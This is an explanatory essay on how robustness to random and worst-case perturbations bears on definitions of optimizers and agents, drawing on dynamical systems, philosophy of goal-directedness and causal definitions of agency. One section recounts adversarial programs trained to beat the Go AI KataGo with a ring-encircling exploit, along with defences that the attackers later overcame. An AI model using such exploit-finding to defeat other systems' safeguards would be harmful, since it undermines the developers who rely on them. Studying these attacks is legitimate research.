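Other rules make survival much easier. In *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton*, Martínez, Adamatzky and colleagues (2011) studied a variant in which a dead cell comes alive with exactly two live neighbours and a live cell stays alive with two to five. They describe one of its still lifes, six cells across, as indestructible by any perturbation. They use rows of it as walls for channels that carry signals, and these walls contain explosions of live cells that would otherwise spread without limit. The claim of indestructibility can't cover switching off all the pattern's cells at once, because nothing would remain to restore them. It makes sense only for perturbations that reach the pattern from its surroundings, through the rules.

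## Must the system survive random perturbations or the worst ones?

When Filan published his bottle-cap example in 2018, Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, replied by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms to help. Humans could not expect to get it off. Armstrong suggested that a genuine optimizer differs from an ordinary cap in doing its job across a much larger set of environments, some of them possibly hostile.

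Another reader asked how he was counting and weighting the circumstances, and found it easy to think of tasks at which a boulder outperforms a person under a realistic distribution of circumstances. Suppose the task is to be in the same field a year from now. The boulder always succeeds unless somebody tries to remove it, in which case it always fails. A person succeeds in 90 per cent of ordinary years and in half of the years when somebody tries to remove them. The boulder does better than the person only if removal attempts happen in fewer than one year in six.

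Flint could dismiss the boulder because it resists being moved and doesn't return once moved. But the question about weights also applies to systems that do return, such as the fast system and the tolerant one in the comparison of large and small pushes.

Armstrong mentioned in passing that the superintelligent cap would also stay on wherever the ordinary one does. If so, we can rank the two caps without counting or weighting circumstances, since one set contains the other. But the superintelligent cap might come off where the ordinary one stays on, because its code could be corrupted, like that of Flint's robot, or someone could persuade it to come off.

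Letting an adversary choose the perturbation seems to be another way to avoid weighting perturbations. We then need to know only which perturbations are in the class, and the system fails if even one is fatal. The random and worst-case tests can disagree completely. The square-root program recovers from random guesses between 0 and 15 only because the chance of drawing exactly 0 is nil, and an adversary would choose 0.

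### A hundred coordinates

Suppose a system has 100 coordinates, all zero when it is at its target. It recovers from any push unless the push moves the first coordinate above 3. Now suppose a random push moves each coordinate by an independent amount drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The length of such a push is the square root of the sum of the 100 squared amounts, which is nearly always close to 10. The system fails only when the first amount exceeds 3, which happens about once in 741 pushes. An adversary who knows about the first coordinate can push it by 3.01, leave the others alone, and make the system fail every time. This push is less than a third as long as a typical random one. A push of length 3.01 in a random direction would make the system fail less than once in 10¹⁰⁹ tries.

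The share of random pushes that are fatal doesn't determine how small a fatal push can be. The table compares this system with two others that have the same failure rate.

| The system fails if | Random pushes that are fatal | Length of the shortest fatal push |
|---|---|---|
| The first coordinate exceeds 3 | 0.13% | Just over 3 |
| The sum of all 100 coordinates exceeds 30 | 0.13% | Just over 3 |
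| The length of the push exceeds 12.16 | 0.13% | Just over 12.16 |

In the second system, the shortest fatal push moves every coordinate by slightly more than 0.3. Someone who tested one coordinate at a time would see no failure until the push exceeded 30, and might conclude that the system was ten times as tough as it is. In the third system, no direction is worse than any other, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing the direction of a push.

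The gap between the two standards is limited. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if 0.13 per cent of normally distributed random pushes are fatal, then at least half of all such pushes end within a distance of 3 of a fatal one, whatever the shape of the fatal region. So after a typical random push of length 10, an adversary needs to push at most 3 further. If only one random push in a billion is fatal, the distance is about 6. Neither distance depends on the number of coordinates, so both are small compared with a random push in 10,000 coordinates, which has a length of about 100.

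### The smallest fatal push

Several fields have a name for the quantity in the last column of the table. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) calls it the stability threshold and defines it as the smallest distance between an attractor and the border of its basin. The system is guaranteed to withstand any weaker push, and an adversary would choose the push that reaches the border at this "thinnest site". Basin stability, by contrast, can stay almost the same when the basin has one thin place. The paper also notes that it can be easier to disrupt a network by pushing several nodes at once than by pushing one, as in the second system in the table.

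Fluid dynamicists study the same problem in pipes. Smooth flow through a straight pipe appears to recover from every sufficiently small disturbance, however fast the fluid moves, but a larger one can make it turbulent. Chris Pringle and Rich Kerswell (2010) looked for the "minimal seed", the disturbance with the least energy that can trigger turbulence. The method is to fix the energy, search by computer for the disturbance shape that grows most, and repeat at higher energies until one triggers turbulence. Other shapes with the same energy die away.

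The seed shrinks as the flow gets faster. For fluid between two plates sliding past each other, Yohann Duguet and colleagues (2013) estimated that the energy needed to trigger turbulence falls roughly as the Reynolds number to the power −2.7. (The Reynolds number rises with the flow's speed and the channel's size, and falls with the fluid's viscosity.) Doubling the Reynolds number cuts the energy by a factor of about 6.5. The smooth flow remains stable against tiny disturbances throughout, but an adversary needs less and less energy to disrupt it.

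Lukas Halekotte and Ulrike Feudel (2020) applied the idea to networks, calling it the "minimal fatal shock". In models of plants with their pollinators and of the British power grid, they looked for the smallest shock that pushes a whole network out of its desired state, and for the nodes it hits.

In a network, an attacker can choose which nodes to disturb and what state to push them into. *Resilience of networks of multi-stable chaotic systems to targetted attacks* (2019) separates these choices. In one kind of attack, the attacker moves the chosen node into a small region that lies entirely within the basin of a different attractor. In another, the attacker moves it to a random point in a large region, and that point may lie in either basin.

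The number of nodes pushed also matters. Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, extended basin stability to pushes that hit several nodes at once, to estimate how many it takes to make recovery much less likely. *Identifying nodal properties that are crucial for the dynamical robustness* (2018) applies this measure to a ring of elements with two resting states each, like the ball on a line with two valleys. All the elements start in one valley, and then a cluster of 1 to 8 per cent of them is pushed over the ridge. As the links between neighbours get stronger, the chance that the ring recovers jumps from zero to nearly one. But in a very large ring, disturbing even the smallest fixed percentage can carry the whole ring out of its original state. One per cent of 10,000 elements is a cluster of 100, and most of its members have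 only displaced neighbours, which probably explains why they don't go back.

Finding the worst push requires knowledge of the system. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) describes control theory as the study of how to choose inputs that take a system to a desired final state. An adversary has the same problem, except that the desired state is a failure. According to the paper, a controller needs an accurate map of the connections, the laws of motion and the parameter values. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. The paper's example is the human cell, for which the available maps covered less than a fifth of the possible interactions between proteins. There may therefore be a small push that would kill a cell but that no one can yet find.

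### Waiting for a random push to do it

Enough random pushes will also hit the weak spot. If the 100-coordinate system recovers fully between pushes, its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.99865 to the power 1,000, or about 26 per cent.

The same is true of continuous jostling. Suppose a random force of strength σ shakes the ball with two valleys, so that without the valleys its position would wander by a typical distance of σ in one unit of time. A standard approximation for escape over a barrier, which goes back to the physicist Hendrik Kramers, gives the average time for the ball to reach the other valley as about

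4.44 × e^(0.5/σ²)

For σ = 0.3 this is about 1,150 units of time, and for σ = 0.2 it is about 1.2 million. The ball always crosses eventually, so every system that has a way out of its basin fails a test with random jostling and no time limit, just as it fails a test with a sufficiently strong adversary. When we judge a system only up to a stated time, as Flint suggests, the difference between the random and adversarial tests depends on that time limit.

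### Basins with holes everywhere

In the systems discussed so far, the shortest fatal push has a nonzero length, so any shorter push is safe. In 1992 James Alexander, James Yorke and colleagues described systems with what they called "riddled" basins, where no such safe size exists. Almost every starting point close to the target leads to it, but arbitrarily close to each of those points are others that lead elsewhere, and these make up a nonzero share of the neighbourhood.

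A simple system of this kind has two variables. One of them, y, is the distance from the target. The other, x, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines what happens next:

- if x is less than 1/3, y doubles and x becomes 3x
- otherwise, y halves and x becomes (3x − 1)/2

If y ever reaches 1, the system leaves for good. For a random starting x, y doubles on about a third of the steps and halves on the rest, so it tends to shrink. To escape from y = 1/1,024, it has to double ten more times than it halves, and the chance of that ever happening is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Escape is rarer from starts closer to the target at y = 0, so someone testing random starts could get a success rate as near to 100 per cent as they liked by starting close enough.

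If the system starts at x = 1 and y = 1/1,024, the rule leaves x at 1, so y halves forever and the system heads for its target. But if someone nudges x down by (2/3)⁵⁰, which is less than two billionths, the gap between x and 1 grows by half at each step, and after 50 steps x is exactly 0. From then on y doubles at every step, reaching 1 after 60 more steps. With a smaller nudge, the system still escapes, but later.

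For this system the stability threshold is zero. Kosoy's argument that a push within the basin changes nothing still holds, but she could no longer say that every small enough push stays within the basin. Krakovská and colleagues' definition of an attractor excludes such targets, while Kaneko's looser definition includes them. The algorithm in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* can't handle them either, because it relies on smooth basin borders.

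John Sommerer and Edward Ott (1993) found a riddled basin in a model of a particle moving with friction under a regular periodic force, so riddled basins are not confined to artificial rules. They are delicate, though: in the example, the system must stay at exactly y = 0 once it gets there. If we add even a tiny fixed amount to y at every step, almost every trajectory eventually escapes, and the typical case becomes as bad as the worst one.

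### Cells that regrow and cells that interfere

Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) built a cellular automaton, a grid of cells as in the Game of Life, that grows a picture of a lizard from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. At each step, a small neural network updates them based on the cell's own numbers and its neighbours'. Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,000 parameters. In one version, the researchers erased random patches of the picture during training. The trained lizards regrew missing parts, which makes them a good match for Flint's tree.

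Ettore Randazzo and colleagues, including Mordvintsev, tried to subvert automata of this type in 2021. In one experiment, the cells formed the shape of a handwritten digit and had to agree on which digit it was, using only signals from their neighbours. The researchers left the original cells' network unchanged, trained a second network to mislead them, and gave it to a small minority of the cells. That minority could make the whole shape agree on the wrong digit. They also grew hostile cells among those of a lizard-shaped pattern, and could make it lose its tail.

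These experiments do not isolate the effect of choosing the worst perturbation. An erased patch is a single change of state, after which every remaining cell follows the original rule. A hostile cell keeps following a different rule, which is a lasting change to the system's dynamics that the automaton was not trained to withstand. A fairer comparison would be to give the same number of cells an arbitrary rule and measure how often the collective still succeeds.

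### Go programs and their opponents

Go gives a cleaner comparison, because every perturbation is a legal move by the opponent and only the way the opponent chooses moves changes. KataGo, an open-source program, was among the strongest Go players in the world by 2022. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although training it took less than a sixth of the computation used to train KataGo.

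The new program was a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. It beat KataGo by leading it to build a large group of stones in a ring and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high until a few moves before it lost the whole group. KataGo beat strong humans, who could beat amateurs, who could beat the program, which beat KataGo. Because these results form a cycle, the players cannot be ranked on a single scale of robustness.

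Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of KataGo, each with a different defence. One had trained on hand-made positions of the dangerous type, one had trained against new attackers in repeated rounds, and one used a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the older attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91 per cent of their games against the first version, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third, mostly with variations on the same ring. KataGo has kept training since then, so these figures apply only to the versions tested.

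If the target is a won game and the perturbation class is the moves of strong human players before 2022, KataGo is about as clear an optimizer as we could ask for. If the class is all legal sequences of moves, it fails. (Anyone who gives their opponent a free choice of moves fails unless they play perfectly from a winning position.)

### Did Dennett grade agents this way?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on Flint's essay that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used this distinction. As Ngo remembered it, Dennett listed several types of perturbation, including random and adversarial ones, and held that a system is more agentic when it can withstand more of them. Ngo wasn't sure of the source but guessed Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. No passage matching his memory has turned up, though Dennett made several related points.

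The nearest passage is in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), an essay that the book reprints. Dennett argues that we can often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. He imagines Martians who can predict human affairs particle by particle, and an Earthling who overhears a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it, whatever happens at each junction on the way. Dennett says such patterns impose themselves with great vigour, "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". He does not mention hostile perturbations there.

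The same essay does describe a kind of scale, starting with a thermostat. We could give the thermostat more ways to sense and respond to the cold, until it would adapt to a change in its surroundings by changing its own state and go on working. Dennett grades systems here by how richly they connect with their surroundings, without sorting the changes into kinds. He also considers a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is and does. He rejects this example because treating the lectern as an agent predicts nothing we couldn't already predict, and the same reasoning would disqualify the boulder.

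Another of Dennett's scales, the Tower of Generate and Test, ranks creatures by how they try out their options. According to Godfrey-Smith's summary in *Towers and Trees* (2025), Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection, Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error, Popperian creatures can test an action in their heads first, and Gregorian creatures use social tools such as language.

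Dennett does discuss adversaries elsewhere. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) treats free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which people have to protect from those who would turn them into puppets, partly by keeping their thinking private. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) says that when a chess computer is too complex to analyse, its opponent's best hope is to assume that it will choose the most rational move. He adds that such predictions fail wherever the design has a weakness, which anticipates how attackers beat KataGo at Go by finding one.

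Counting the kinds of perturbation each system survives works for comparing two systems only when one survives every kind the other does. For example, a system that survives both random and hostile pushes does better than one that survives only random ones. Otherwise, the count depends on how we divide up the kinds. A boulder withstands hunger, boredom and a year of winter weather, none of which a person reliably withstands, but we could count these as three kinds of perturbation or as one.

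### Choosing between the two standards

A worst-case test with no limit on the adversary rejects nearly every system we would want to call an optimizer. A few milligrams of the right poison would stop any of Flint's builders, and a suitable weedkiller would stop his tree from growing back. By contrast, a system that obeys dx/dt = −x, which can only shrink a number, returns to zero after any single push, even one chosen by an adversary. The test would rank this system above the builders, even though they can deal with fallen walls, missing bricks and bad weather.

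Limiting the adversary avoids this result but requires further choices. We could allow only pushes up to a given size, but if the system is a person, we would again have to compare unlike pushes, such as a shove and a dose of poison. We would also have to decide what the adversary knows and how much computer time it has, since a saboteur with KataGo's code and a few months of computer time is much more dangerous than a stranger who plays against it.

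Testing against typical perturbations agrees better with our judgement of the builders, the tree and KataGo, but the result then depends on the distribution of perturbations. In the 100-coordinate system, doubling the standard deviation of the pushes raises the failure rate from 0.13 to 6.7 per cent, and halving it instead lowers the rate to one in a billion. Even with the standard deviation kept at 1, the failure rate depends on the distribution's shape. If each coordinate's push comes from a uniform distribution, it never exceeds 1.73, and the system never fails.

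The distribution also changes when the perturbations come from people, because they look for weaknesses and share what they find. A possible compromise is to grade a system by how much effort it takes to find a perturbation that defeats it. In the 100-coordinate system, an adversary who knows that only one coordinate matters can find a push that defeats the system in at most 200 tries, by pushing each coordinate in both directions. An adversary who doesn't know this and tries only random directions at the same length would never find one.

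By this measure KataGo was hard to beat in 2022, because nobody had found the ring attack and finding it took a lot of computation. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had studied the attack, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. The program was no weaker than before, but beating it now took very little effort.

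## Must the system find another way when its usual route is blocked?

An adversary can also block a system's route to the target without moving the system. Some philosophers and computer scientists regard this as the most informative perturbation. A system that finds another route seems to be pursuing the target itself, while one that stops may only have been following a path that happened to lead there.

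William James (1918) gave the classic example in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Iron filings near a magnet fly to it and stick. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo heads for Juliet as directly as the filings head for the magnet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on accident, while Romeo's goal is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely.

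Getting past a wall is harder than recovering from a push, because the way round the wall first leads away from the target. Suppose the wall is 10 metres long, with Romeo at the middle of one side and Juliet a metre away on the other. To go round the end, Romeo has to move from 1 metre to 5.1 metres away from her. A system that only ever moves closer to its target will stay at the wall, as iron filings drawn to a magnet stay against a card placed in between.

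James treated the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind, and he described experiments that applied this criterion to frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes argued that if the acid merely triggered the right leg, the frog would only have waved the stump. James declined to say whether they were right. He noted that the frog's movements are almost as regular as a jumping jack's, and that an observer who relied on this criterion alone could not tell reflexes from deliberate acts.

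Rivers are a problem for the criterion too. When a landslide blocks a river, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point of the rim, and often cuts a new channel to the sea. The river has found another way, but few people would say it has a mind.

Flint's definition of an optimizing system does not require detours. A commenter on his essay asked about an example from Ramana Kumar, in which somebody adds a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy, and whether this makes the galaxy a system optimizing for a really big black hole. Flint said that it does, and that a large planet that swallows its smaller neighbours would also qualify. He compared both to a ball rolling downhill, and conceded that a black hole doesn't respond in any meaningful way to hurdles. One such hurdle is sideways motion, which would keep the Earth in its orbit if a black hole of the same mass replaced the Sun.

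Flint took this to show that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. He still wanted to count the ball and the black hole as optimizing systems, and to place a robot that lifts the ball over a barrier higher on the same scale. Most of the writers below include the requirement to find another route in the definition.

### Persistence and plasticity

To explain goal-directed behaviour without supposing that the future goal acts on the present, the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1947 that the important property was plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal by different causal chains in different circumstances. He defined a system's variancy as the collection of all sets of outside circumstances in which it would reach the goal from a given state. This is the largest class of perturbations for which the system passes the recovery test. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics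 of Spooky Teleology*, builds on the same concept for the opposite purpose, to define a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would deny exists.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, distinguished plasticity from persistence. A process is plastic if it can reach its goal by alternative routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if changes within the system make up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The regulation of human body temperature is an example of both. On a hot day the blood vessels in the skin widen and the person sweats, and on a cold day the vessels narrow and the person shivers.

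Kosoy argues that the perturbation clause is redundant because pushing a system to a new state is no different from starting it there. Recovering from a push and reaching the target from a different starting state then seem to be the same property. But a system can carry a memory of where it has been, and a push may change its position without changing that memory. The pushed system may therefore behave differently from one that started in the new position.

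Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* show the difference. They keep a running record of the distance and direction to the nest, so they can walk straight home from wherever they find food. If an experimenter carries a homeward-bound ant 10 metres to the east, it walks the remembered distance and direction, arrives about 10 metres east of the nest, and starts to search there. Kosoy's argument still holds, because a full description of the ant includes its memory, and an ant that had walked to that spot would have a different memory. But someone who recorded only the ants' positions would find them highly plastic and much less persistent.

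Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, tried to measure goal-directedness instead of seeking necessary and sufficient conditions for it, on which philosophers had not agreed. They concluded that it is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. This makes it hard to rank systems on a single scale, as it was with speed of return and size of basin. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, don't require both components. For them, a system's behaviour is genuinely goal-directed only if the system compensates for perturbations *or* uses alternative strategies. The system must also start an action in relation to a goal, and stop appropriately when it succeeds or gives up.

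### Nagel's independence condition

A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point from many starting positions, and a force brings it back when it is pushed. It seems both plastic and persistent, but Nagel did not want to call it goal-directed. He therefore also required the variables involved to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another at that moment.

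Nagel's independence condition excludes the pendulum if the two variables are its displacement and the force that restores it. For small swings, a pendulum 1 metre long accelerates back towards the centre at 9.8 times its displacement, so at 10 centimetres the acceleration must be 0.98 metres per second squared. Air temperature does not fix the width of a person's blood vessels in this way, since a drug can widen them on a cold day. The body has a mechanism that normally coordinates the two, and Nagel wanted to pick out systems with such mechanisms.

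But whether a system meets the condition depends on which variables we choose. If we describe the pendulum by its position and velocity, it meets the condition. These variables are independent, because we can start the bob at 10 centimetres with any velocity. The velocity then changes in a way that brings the bob back, and if it had stayed at zero, the bob would have stayed at 10 centimetres. The ball that moves as if through treacle doesn't meet the condition, because its position fixes its velocity. So a ball counts as goal-directed when it rolls freely but not when it moves through a thick enough fluid.

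The thermostat has a similar problem. If its switch closed at exactly 18°C, the temperature would fix the state of the switch and the thermostat would fail the test. Real thermostats have a gap between the temperatures at which the switch closes and opens. One might close its switch at 17.5°C and open it at 18.5°C, so the switch can be in either state between those temperatures. The thermostat then passes, but only because of this gap, which engineers include to stop the heater from switching on and off too often.

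The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two other objections to accounts of this kind in 1959. A cat may wait at an empty mousehole. Its behaviour is directed at catching a mouse, but no causal chain in its circumstances leads to one. Waiting by the hole would also get the cat a bowl of cream if its owner happened to bring one, so we cannot tell from plasticity alone that the cat is after the mouse and not the cream. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the difference between correct and mistaken action, so it easily accommodates the cat at the empty hole. Flint's definition does not accommodate such cases, because a person who searches a house for keys that are at the bottom of the sea will never reach the target set, however many obstacles they get past.

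### One mechanism or many

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) asks what entitles us to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He answers that explaining it this way is sometimes the only way to see what a set of actions has in common. An animal may get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. We can explain each episode chemically, but no chemical description covers all of them and nothing else the animal does. The description "food-seeking" picks out just these episodes, and it also lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett calls this the unity condition.

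Suppose instead that a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we gain nothing by adding that the creature wants food. Bennett applied the same reasoning to the thermostat. Dennett had said that we could treat a thermostat as closing its switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees Fahrenheit and believed it was colder. But in every episode, a low temperature is followed by a closed switch. Bennett allowed that the condition is a matter of degree, but said some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

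The ball in a valley also fails, since it always rolls downhill. The river fails because one rule, that water flows towards wherever its surface is lower, covers both its old channel and its detour. A robot that can push a ball, lift it or dig away a barrier might pass, if the situations in which it does these things have nothing in common except that the action it takes would get the ball to the bottom.

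Bennett also allowed for mistakes, such as a fly-catching animal snapping at a bit of bark about the size and shape of a fly. He compared each situation with a "comparison set" of similar situations in which the animal could get food, and asked whether its movement would be likely to succeed in those. By this test the snap at the bark is food-seeking, because it would have worked on a fly, and the cat at the empty hole is likewise hunting.

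The unity condition also helps us identify the target. If a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb a tree, it may have wanted them to believe that a leopard was near, or just to climb. To find out which, Bennett would look for occasions when climbing was not the right response to a leopard and see whether the monkey still called. To test what Scheffler's cat is after, we could put cream somewhere else and see whether the cat leaves the hole.

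In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", where a tropism is a fixed response to a stimulus. If we have seen an animal get food in five ways, we can always list the five stimuli and their responses without using the word "food". The list becomes inadequate only when the animal finds a sixth way. Dennett observed that Bennett had in effect changed his question to ask when we may expect more stimulus-response links than we have seen. Bennett answered that evolution or learning might justify the expectation, and Dennett agreed.

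Dennett and Bennett still disagreed about whether any system really meets the standard. Dennett thought that no system tracks what is appropriate in a principled way, and that systems only approximate this, some better than others, as real bearings approximate frictionless ones. Some engineers adopt whatever design occurs to them and others have brilliant insights, and he asked how flexible an engineer must be to count as the real thing. Bennett had already accepted that there are degrees, so the dispute comes down to whether the thermostat is at the bottom of the scale or below it. The test they shared, how the system behaves in situations nobody has yet observed, is more useful than this dispute for choosing a perturbation class.

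### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

Kumar and other researchers, led by Zachary Kenton, formalized this test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Roughly, they define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

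Their example is a mouse that looks for cheese on an icy floor, where it may slip. Suppose the cheese is on the right and the mouse slips to the opposite side one time in five. It should head right, which gets it the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips four times in five, it should head left. A mouse that switches has responded to a change in what its actions do, even though the cheese and the mouse's starting position are the same.

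Kenton and colleagues pair every variable in a causal model with a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change in response. If the rule behind a choice responds to changes in the mechanism of some outcome, the choice may be an agent's decision. To check that the outcome matters for its own sake, they cut its links to the variables it affects. For example, the mouse's position matters only because of the cheese, so if position no longer affected who got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

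Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. A simple model shows the effect. The temperature T of a room changes by

dT/dt = −0.1 × (T − outside temperature) + 3 × (1 if the heater is on, 0 if not)

degrees per hour, and the thermostat turns the heater on when T is below 18°C. Compare it with a controller that runs the heater briefly once a day to find out whether it warms or cools the room, and acts accordingly until the next day. The table shows where each room settles if it starts at 20°C.

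| Change | Outside | Thermostat | Controller that checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5°C | 18°C | 18°C |
| Colder weather | −5°C | 18°C | 18°C |
| Open window (heat escapes three times as fast) | 5°C | 15°C | 15°C |
| Heater cools instead of heating | 5°C | −25°C | 5°C |
| Heater cools instead of heating | 35°C | 35°C | 18°C |

The thermostat copes with cold weather as well as the controller does, and neither can make up for the open window, because the heater is too weak. They differ only when the heater is reversed so that it cools the room. The thermostat then runs it in cold weather, making the room colder, and leaves it off in hot weather, when it should be on. The two devices would rank equally under a perturbation class that contains only changes in the weather.

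Kenton and colleagues therefore say that an existing thermostat is not an agent. They add that its designers would have made it differently had they known about the change to the heater, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. The same holds for a bottle cap, whose designers would have made it wider for a wider bottle. This fits Filan's original reaction that the cap's designers had done the optimizing. The ball in a natural valley fails the test even if we include the process that created it, since nobody would have changed it if the valley had a different shape. A marble run passes if we include its builder.

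The definition therefore leaves open how long to wait for the system to adapt, and which people and processes may take part in the adaptation. Kenton and colleagues note that most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) change only if someone retrains them. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which gives a different result for the thermostat. It compares how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well random guessing predicts them. For one choice between two options, the highest possible score is one bit. A thermostat reaches it because the goal of keeping the room near 18°C predicts every position of its switch. The score falls to zero if the switch has no influence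 on the temperature, so the measure depends on the effects of the device's actions. But it doesn't require the thermostat to change its rule when those effects change.

### What performing well under many shifts requires

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that a system must have learned an approximate causal model of its world to pass a test of this kind. The system passes if its regret, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible score in the same conditions, stays low across a wide enough class of changes to that world. If its regret is zero, the model is exact.

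The proof recovers the model from the system's choices. Suppose a person scores 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home in the dry, and 0 otherwise. We want to find the chance of rain, p, that their choices imply. We tell them that with probability q someone will intervene to keep the day dry, whatever would have happened. The chance of rain is now (1 − q)p, and the best choice is to take the umbrella only if this exceeds one half. If the person stops taking it when q reaches 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

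If we allow the person a regret of up to 0.1, they may switch at any chance of rain between 45 and 55 per cent. From the same observation, we can then infer only that p lies between 0.72 and 0.88. Halving the allowed regret would halve the width of this range for p.

To infer causes as well as probabilities, we repeat the procedure with other interventions. If somebody jams a barometer so that it reads "rain", a person who chooses well will still act as if p were 0.8. If somebody clears the sky of clouds, that person will leave the umbrella at home. We can tell from these choices that the person treats clouds as a cause of rain and the barometer reading as an effect of the weather. A person who had only learned that low readings go with rain would do badly once the barometer was jammed.

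The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision must not change anything else that affects the score. Carrying an umbrella satisfies this, since it doesn't change the weather.
- The best decision must differ between some of the conditions.
- The class of shifts has to include all random mixtures of interventions on single variables, and the system responds to a description of the shift, so it does not have to discover the shift for itself.
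- The result holds for almost all causal models, and the exceptions are models whose probabilities happen to cancel exactly.

The need for the best decision to differ explains why a thermostat can do so well while knowing so little. If only the weather varies, the same rule is best every time, and the theorem does not require the thermostat to have learned anything. Once the class includes reversed heaters, no single rule is best and the thermostat's regret becomes large. The controller's daily check gives it a one-fact causal model, whether the heater warms or cools. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover either device, because switching on the heater changes the temperature, which affects the score. One would have to treat the whole next hour's comfort as a single score.)

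The result also does not show where in the system the model is. A table with a good response for each possible shift would satisfy its conditions, because anyone could work out the causal model from the table.

Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, later dropped the assumption that a decision has no side effects. *General agents contain world models* (2025) keeps the world's laws fixed and varies the goal instead. The system must be able to achieve many goals that take several steps, in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can reach and observe. The paper shows that we can then work out the probability of each transition between states from the system's choices between goals. For example, we can ask it to choose between making a certain move succeed at most 30 times in 100 and making it succeed more than 30 times, then raise the number until its choice changes.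 The longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the model we can recover.

This perturbation is closer to retargeting than to an obstacle. The later paper also shows that a system whose goals extend only to the next step need not contain a model. A thermostat with a dial can be set to any temperature, but it responds only to the present reading, so being easy to retarget does not show that it contains a model.

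Bellot, Richens and Everitt also asked in 2025 how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment could predict its behaviour in a new one, assuming that a world model guides the agent. They derived limits on these predictions that hold no matter how much the observer has seen of the old environment. So two systems can behave identically until somebody changes what their actions do. The thermostat and the controller, for example, behave identically in all ordinary weather.

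### Not knowing which universe it is in

Kosoy also complained that Flint's essay leaves out learning. She wrote that an agent can steer an entire class of universes towards an outcome "without knowing in advance in which universe it was placed". She finds the same idea in the theory of reinforcement learning, in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, and in Yudkowsky's phrase "cross domain". She argued that without this requirement, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions than AI does.

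Kosoy's criterion is stricter than the others in one respect, because her agent has to learn for itself, while it is acting, how the universe works. Richens and Everitt's system responds to a stated shift, and Kenton and colleagues accept adaptation by a designer.

Taken literally, though, her description fits a ball in a valley. Suppose the possible universes are all smooth bowls, deep or shallow, with the bottom in any position. A ball will roll to the lowest point of whichever bowl it is in, with no prior information about the bowl. Similarly, a thermostat can hold its set temperature through any mild winter. Learning is needed only when universes that look the same at the start require different actions, as when one room has a heater and another has a cooler disguised as a heater.

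Suppose a device must press one of two identical buttons every minute for 100 minutes. In one universe the left button warms the room and the right one does nothing, and in the other the effects are reversed. A device that always presses left warms the room for 100 minutes in the first universe and not at all in the second. A device that presses left once and switches if nothing happens warms it for 100 minutes in the first and 99 in the second. Its regret, the number of minutes of warming it loses compared with always pressing the working button, is never more than one, and no device can guarantee less without choosing at random.

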